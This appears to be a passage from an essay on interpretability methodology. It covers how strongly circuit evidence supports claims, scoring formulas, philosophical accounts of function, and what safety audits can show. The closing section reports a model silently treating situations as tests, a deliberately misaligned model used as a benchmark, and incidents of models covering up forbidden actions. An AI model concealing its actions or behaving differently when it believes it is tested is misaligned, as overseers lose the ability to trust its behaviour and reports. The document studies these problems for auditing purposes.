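Claims about circuits vary a lot in strength, and evidence for a weak claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for a stronger one. For example, calling two heads "agreement heads" is a much stronger claim than saying that their directions helped GPT-2 small choose the right verb on some prompts.

| Claim | Metric-defined circuit | Loss-defined component | Further test |
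|---|---|---|---|
| These units affect this choice on these prompts | Supports it, once someone has actually patched the units | Shows only that the units matter to the output or loss on some texts | Patch the units and score the choice |
| They suffice for it | Supports it under the stated ablation | Rarely supports it, since the model uses many components at once | Run the units alone under several ablations |
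| This is the mechanism for the task | Offers one candidate | Offers one only after someone links components to the task | Search for rivals, and test each proposed step in the intact model |
| This is a part of the model, whatever we ask of it | Doesn't support it | Supports it in part, but depends on the corpus, the target and the kind of unit | Repeat with new seeds, corpora and settings |
| Nothing else matters | Supports it for the chosen score at most | Supports it for the corpus average at most | Ablate everything else in the most harmful way available |
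| This holds on other inputs | Doesn't support it | Supports it for similar text, on average | Try new inputs, including some likely to break the explanation |
| Editing this part will change only this behaviour | Doesn't support it | Doesn't support it, though a part that is active on few texts is a better candidate | Make the edit and measure what else changes |

### Effects and sufficiency

Contrastive experiments are well suited to the first claim. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model got all of them right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended harm. They found that features for harm and refusal together reduce attention to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. The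 report is preliminary, but this is good evidence that the feature affects the choice between two answer letters on these questions. It doesn't show whether the same feature operates when the model withholds information in a long written answer.

For stronger claims, Barez and colleagues define two scores:

necessity = 1 − (score with the units ablated) / (score of the full model)

sufficiency = (score with everything else ablated) / (score of the full model)

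Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, falls to 3 without the circuit's units, and is 3.6 with only those units. Sufficiency is 0.9, but necessity is 0.25, perhaps because other parts take over, as the backup heads do on the name task. A researcher could claim that the units are enough for the behaviour, but not that the model depends on them. Barez and colleagues also recommend running both tests on random sets of units of the same size. If those sets often reach 0.9 too, the circuit isn't informative.

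Both formulas are valid only for scores where higher is better and zero means the behaviour is absent, so they don't work for a loss. In the earlier toy example, removing part B raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.76, which would give a necessity of 1 − 0.76/0.17, or about −3.5.

Testing a single loss-defined component for sufficiency is also odd, because VPD's components work in large groups and one alone would predict almost nothing. A researcher would have to assemble the components that produce a chosen prediction, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for "her", and would then be using a task metric again.

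### Calling it "the" mechanism

A circuit is the mechanism for a task only if the intact model uses it and no rival explanation fits equally well. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two groups that studied the same algorithmic task and produced rival explanations of the same model, which both looked valid but contradicted each other.

One of the criteria Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose for choosing between explanations is that a good one should be hard to vary. They define this as being at a local maximum of

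log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

If dropping an edge from a circuit lowers the complexity by 2 and the log probability by 0.5, then log probability minus complexity rises by 1.5, so the original circuit was too easy to vary. This result depends on how one measures complexity, and two quite different circuits can both be local maxima. The criterion can therefore eliminate bad explanations but may not leave just one. *Explanation Multiplicity* found that defensible choices of method gave different summaries of the name circuit 73% of the time, so finding one circuit is weak grounds for calling it "the" circuit.

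Whether the intact model uses the circuit is a separate question. Barez and colleagues recommend an interchange test, which copies a part's activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If certain heads signal that "John" is the repeated name, patching them from a matching sentence that repeats "Mary" should change the model's answer from "Mary" to "John". The rest of the model stays intact, so the test avoids the concern that a pruned network may compute the answer differently from the full model.

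### Two senses of "function"

Researchers often describe a circuit by the functions of its parts, such as copying a name. Philosophers of biology use "function" in two senses, and what researchers claim with such a description depends on which sense they mean.

Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of a larger system that someone wants to explain. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. It could function as a noise-maker in an explanation of how the sound of a heartbeat affects someone psychologically. Functions are therefore relative to an analysis, but the analysis still has to be correct. If a pruned circuit gets the right name by a method that the full model doesn't use, its parts have functions in the pruned network but not in how the full model does the task.

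Cummins adds that such an analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the capacity and different in kind from it, and when the parts fit together in a more complex way. The three-step account of the name task does fairly well by this standard, since noticing a repetition and copying a word are both simpler than working out who received a drink. A list of a thousand edges that jointly raise the logit difference does badly, because "helps raise the logit difference" mostly restates the behaviour.

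Selected-effect accounts, which Larry Wright and Karen Neander defended in different forms, define a function by its history. In Millikan's version, in *Biofunctions*, a part's functions are roughly the effects that helped earlier copies of it survive and be reproduced in preference to their competitors. Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping kept earlier animals alive. A deaf ear still has the function of hearing, even though it contributes nothing to hearing. Millikan considers both senses useful because Cummins's helps explain how a system works and the historical one helps explain why it has the parts it has.

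Metric-defined circuits fit Cummins's sense closely. Millikan points out that someone analysing a washing machine has to choose an output, such as clean clothes rather than rattling dishes. They must also specify the operating conditions, such as a level floor, and the permitted inputs, which might include mains electricity but not a person turning the agitator by hand. In a circuit claim, the output corresponds to the score, the operating conditions to the ablation, and the permitted inputs to the prompts.

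### Does a loss-defined component have a history?

Loss-defined components have functions in Cummins's sense rather than the historical sense, even though training lowers the loss. Gradients at the final weights and VPD's masks both measure how the finished model responds to changes. This makes both methods forward-looking, in the distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* draws between backward-looking and forward-looking accounts of function. The components they find have functions relative to a very broad capacity, either predicting a corpus or producing the model's usual output.

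A part's current effect on the loss can easily differ from its effect earlier in training. For example, it might have lowered the loss early on and become redundant when the model learned something better. Removing it now would change nothing, although its earlier effect could explain why it formed.

Conversely, a part can affect a trained model's output even though training never favoured it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behaviour and that arise because the model squeezes many computations into limited space. They score each connection in a one-layer transformer on how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps. A harmful connection can have a large effect on the output, so a method that reproduces the output would have to keep it. In an earlier toy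 model, the team found that a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit they had trained the model to implement. This suggests that the loss is the better guide to what training favoured, although the researchers had chosen the toy model's circuit themselves.

POLCA is closer to the historical sense because it attributes actual changes in the loss to actual changes in the parameters. But Millikan's definition requires a population of competing copies, and training normally adjusts only one set of weights. Buller notes in *Etiological theories* that some looser historical formulations require only that a part be a reproduction of items that had the same effect, without mentioning selection. A late checkpoint could perhaps count as a modified copy of an earlier one under such a definition.

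In one respect, the historical sense suits networks better than it suits animals. Cummins argues that a structure's usefulness can't explain why an organism has it, because mutations arise whether or not they are useful and selection only removes the harmful ones. Millikan disagrees, arguing that a trait that helped an ancestor survive is part of why its descendants exist to have it. Most of this dispute doesn't apply to gradient descent, which computes each change to the weights from that change's expected effect on the loss.

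The claim "training produced this part of the network because it does X" may be true, but it needs evidence from training. A researcher could go back to a checkpoint from before the part formed, remove the examples on which X helps, and continue training. If the part still forms, X probably isn't the reason for it. If it doesn't, a second run with the same number of unrelated examples removed would show whether having less data was the cause.

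### Which training loss?

Historical claims about current models have a further problem, because these models are usually trained on more than one objective. After pretraining, developers typically train a model on examples of good responses and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more likely.

A part of a model can reduce one loss and increase another. Suppose a dangerous question is usually followed by an answer in web text and by a refusal in the fine-tuning data. One part of the model lowers the probability of the answer's first token from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises that of the refusal's first token from 0.1 to 0.8. The part raises the pretraining loss on the answer's first token by ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, and lowers the fine-tuning loss on the refusal's first token by the same amount. If we ranked parts by their effect on pretraining loss, we would call this one harmful,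 even though fine-tuning may have produced it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't even have a correct next token. In its simplest form, the model generates a response and receives a score for it. The gradient at the logits for each generated token is then

v = A (p − y)

y is the token the model generated, and A is how much better the response scored than expected. If A is 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient for that token. If A is −1, it points the opposite way, so training makes the token less likely. The same text can therefore push the parameters in either direction, depending on how the response scored.

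"The training loss" is ambiguous unless a researcher also names the stage of training and the data. Gradient Atoms used the loss from instruction tuning, so its steering results concern what that stage could change. A researcher who matches the model's own output doesn't have to choose among the training objectives, but can't tell which objective favoured a given part of the model. They still have to choose a corpus, and that choice affects which behaviours appear. For example, a chat model may never refuse anything in a corpus of encyclopedia articles.

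### Is a part less real if it depends on the question?

The philosopher Carl Craver holds that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon and that human interests influence where people draw its boundaries, but that the causal relations within those boundaries are still real. On this view, even if researchers need to choose a task before they can find a circuit, they haven't invented the causal relations in it. Head 11.10, for example, lowers the correct name's logit on the name sentences whether or not the chosen score detects this effect.

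In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata takes the stronger position that a network's own neurons and circuits are its legible building blocks. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were. If language models are similar, a researcher's question would only determine which existing parts to look at.

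A neuron has a special status because the network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. But being easy to interpret doesn't make something a unit of computation, and other work from Goodfire, where Cammarata is based, has found computations that run across several attention heads. Goodfire's researchers therefore list quite different things as a network's natural parts. Each list could be useful, but neither yet gives the network's parts "whatever we ask".

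In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of this research is to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. Goodfire's evidence includes a test in which switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in certain layers raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats, that would be a rise of 0.058 nats. The rise could be spread evenly across tokens, or it could come entirely from 1% of them, each with a loss 5.8 nats higher. The average would be the same in both cases, but the second would be disastrous for whatever the model does on those tokens.

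Researchers can claim that a part belongs to the model, whichever task they test, only if they find it repeatedly across seeds, corpora and training targets. The parts VPD finds don't meet this standard so far, because most lack a close counterpart in a second run.

### Completeness, new inputs and edits

"Nothing else matters" is the hardest claim to support, and the choice of scale can make the evidence look very different. For methods that reconstruct activations, Barez and colleagues suggest measuring

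loss recovery = (reconstructed loss − ablated loss) / (original loss − ablated loss)

The same formula can be applied to VPD. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0 gives 2.94. If the ablated baseline is a model that gives every token the same probability, its loss is 10.8, and loss recovery is 97%. Bushnaq and colleagues instead measure how much of the pretraining compute is recovered, which is 12% for the same pieces. Neither figure shows that the removed pieces don't matter. The adversarial test is more relevant to that claim, and the decomposition failed it after enough steps.

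For claims about other inputs, it matters whether an explanation was tested on data that helped to produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare success on such data to a training score and success on new data to a test score. They add that the new data can come from the same distribution or from a deliberate search for counterexamples. Only a search for counterexamples exposed the faulty pronoun circuits.

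Barez and colleagues also propose a score for whether a unit's effect survives rewording:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across rewordings) / (average squared effect)

If a unit adds 3 to the logit difference with one wording and 1 with another, the variance is 1 and the average squared effect is 5, so consistency is 0.8. That seems high for an effect that varies threefold, so it would help to report the individual effects too. Coverage, another of their scores, is the fraction of inputs on which the effect exceeds a threshold in either direction. A unit that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero but full coverage at a threshold of 1.

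A claim about editing concerns everything else the part does. Cummins gives the example of an assembly line that makes several products, where a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product and essential to another. Studying a single product can't show what would happen if the worker left. Barez and colleagues measure this with

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / (sum of |effects| on the target and the control behaviours)

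If an intervention has an effect of 3 on the target and effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three controls, its specificity is the target's share of the total effect, 3/4 or 0.75. Adding 30 controls that each change by 0.1 lowers the specificity of the same intervention to 3/7, or 0.43. The score therefore depends on which controls the researcher includes, and the effects must be measured on comparable scales. Measuring the change in output over a whole corpus, as in VPD's emoticon edit, avoids listing controls but can again hide a serious change in a rare behaviour.

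### What an audit can conclude

A safety audit investigates whether a model behaves dangerously and why. Contrastive circuits suit audits where the auditors already suspect something specific. For example, the harm-statement experiment began with a known drop in accuracy and was meant to find its cause. It would not have revealed whether the model also withholds answers for an unrelated reason, because its prompts varied only the harmful intent.

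Unsupervised methods can find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Both are trained only to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods. AI agents with access to the descriptions also did better than agents without them on a benchmark for finding out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

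This method doesn't use the model's loss or look for circuits, so it falls outside both definitions. It shows that an audit can benefit from a search without a named task, but a description of an activation is weaker evidence than a mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that models trained to describe activations can work out the original text and infer a plausible explanation from that. They report that recent studies found this failure severe and common. The independent checks on Opus 4.6 are therefore essential, and other descriptions would need their own.

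An unsupervised search can also miss the behaviour an auditor most wants to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in ten million. A sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no example, but if the model has 100 million conversations a day, the behaviour would still occur about ten times. An auditor can improve the odds by searching conversations where the danger is more likely, such as those where an agent has access to passwords. But the auditor then has to guess where danger is likely, and the result no longer describes ordinary use.

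The two largest shifts in the field's stated aims have been towards narrower claims. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that the team needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

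According to Lindsey, incident investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the context led to its decision. The second question is contrastive, so an investigator can test it by removing a suspected feature from the context, running the model many times, and seeing how often the action still occurs. If the rate falls from 40% to 2%, the feature made a large difference in that situation. The investigator can claim this without a complete list of the model's parts.

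These changes in priorities are good evidence about which claims the two teams now find worth pursuing, but weaker evidence about whether a complete account is possible, since a team under pressure to investigate incidents would have reason to change course either way. Assuring people that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour still means claiming that nothing outside the explanation matters, and explaining an incident can't support that claim.
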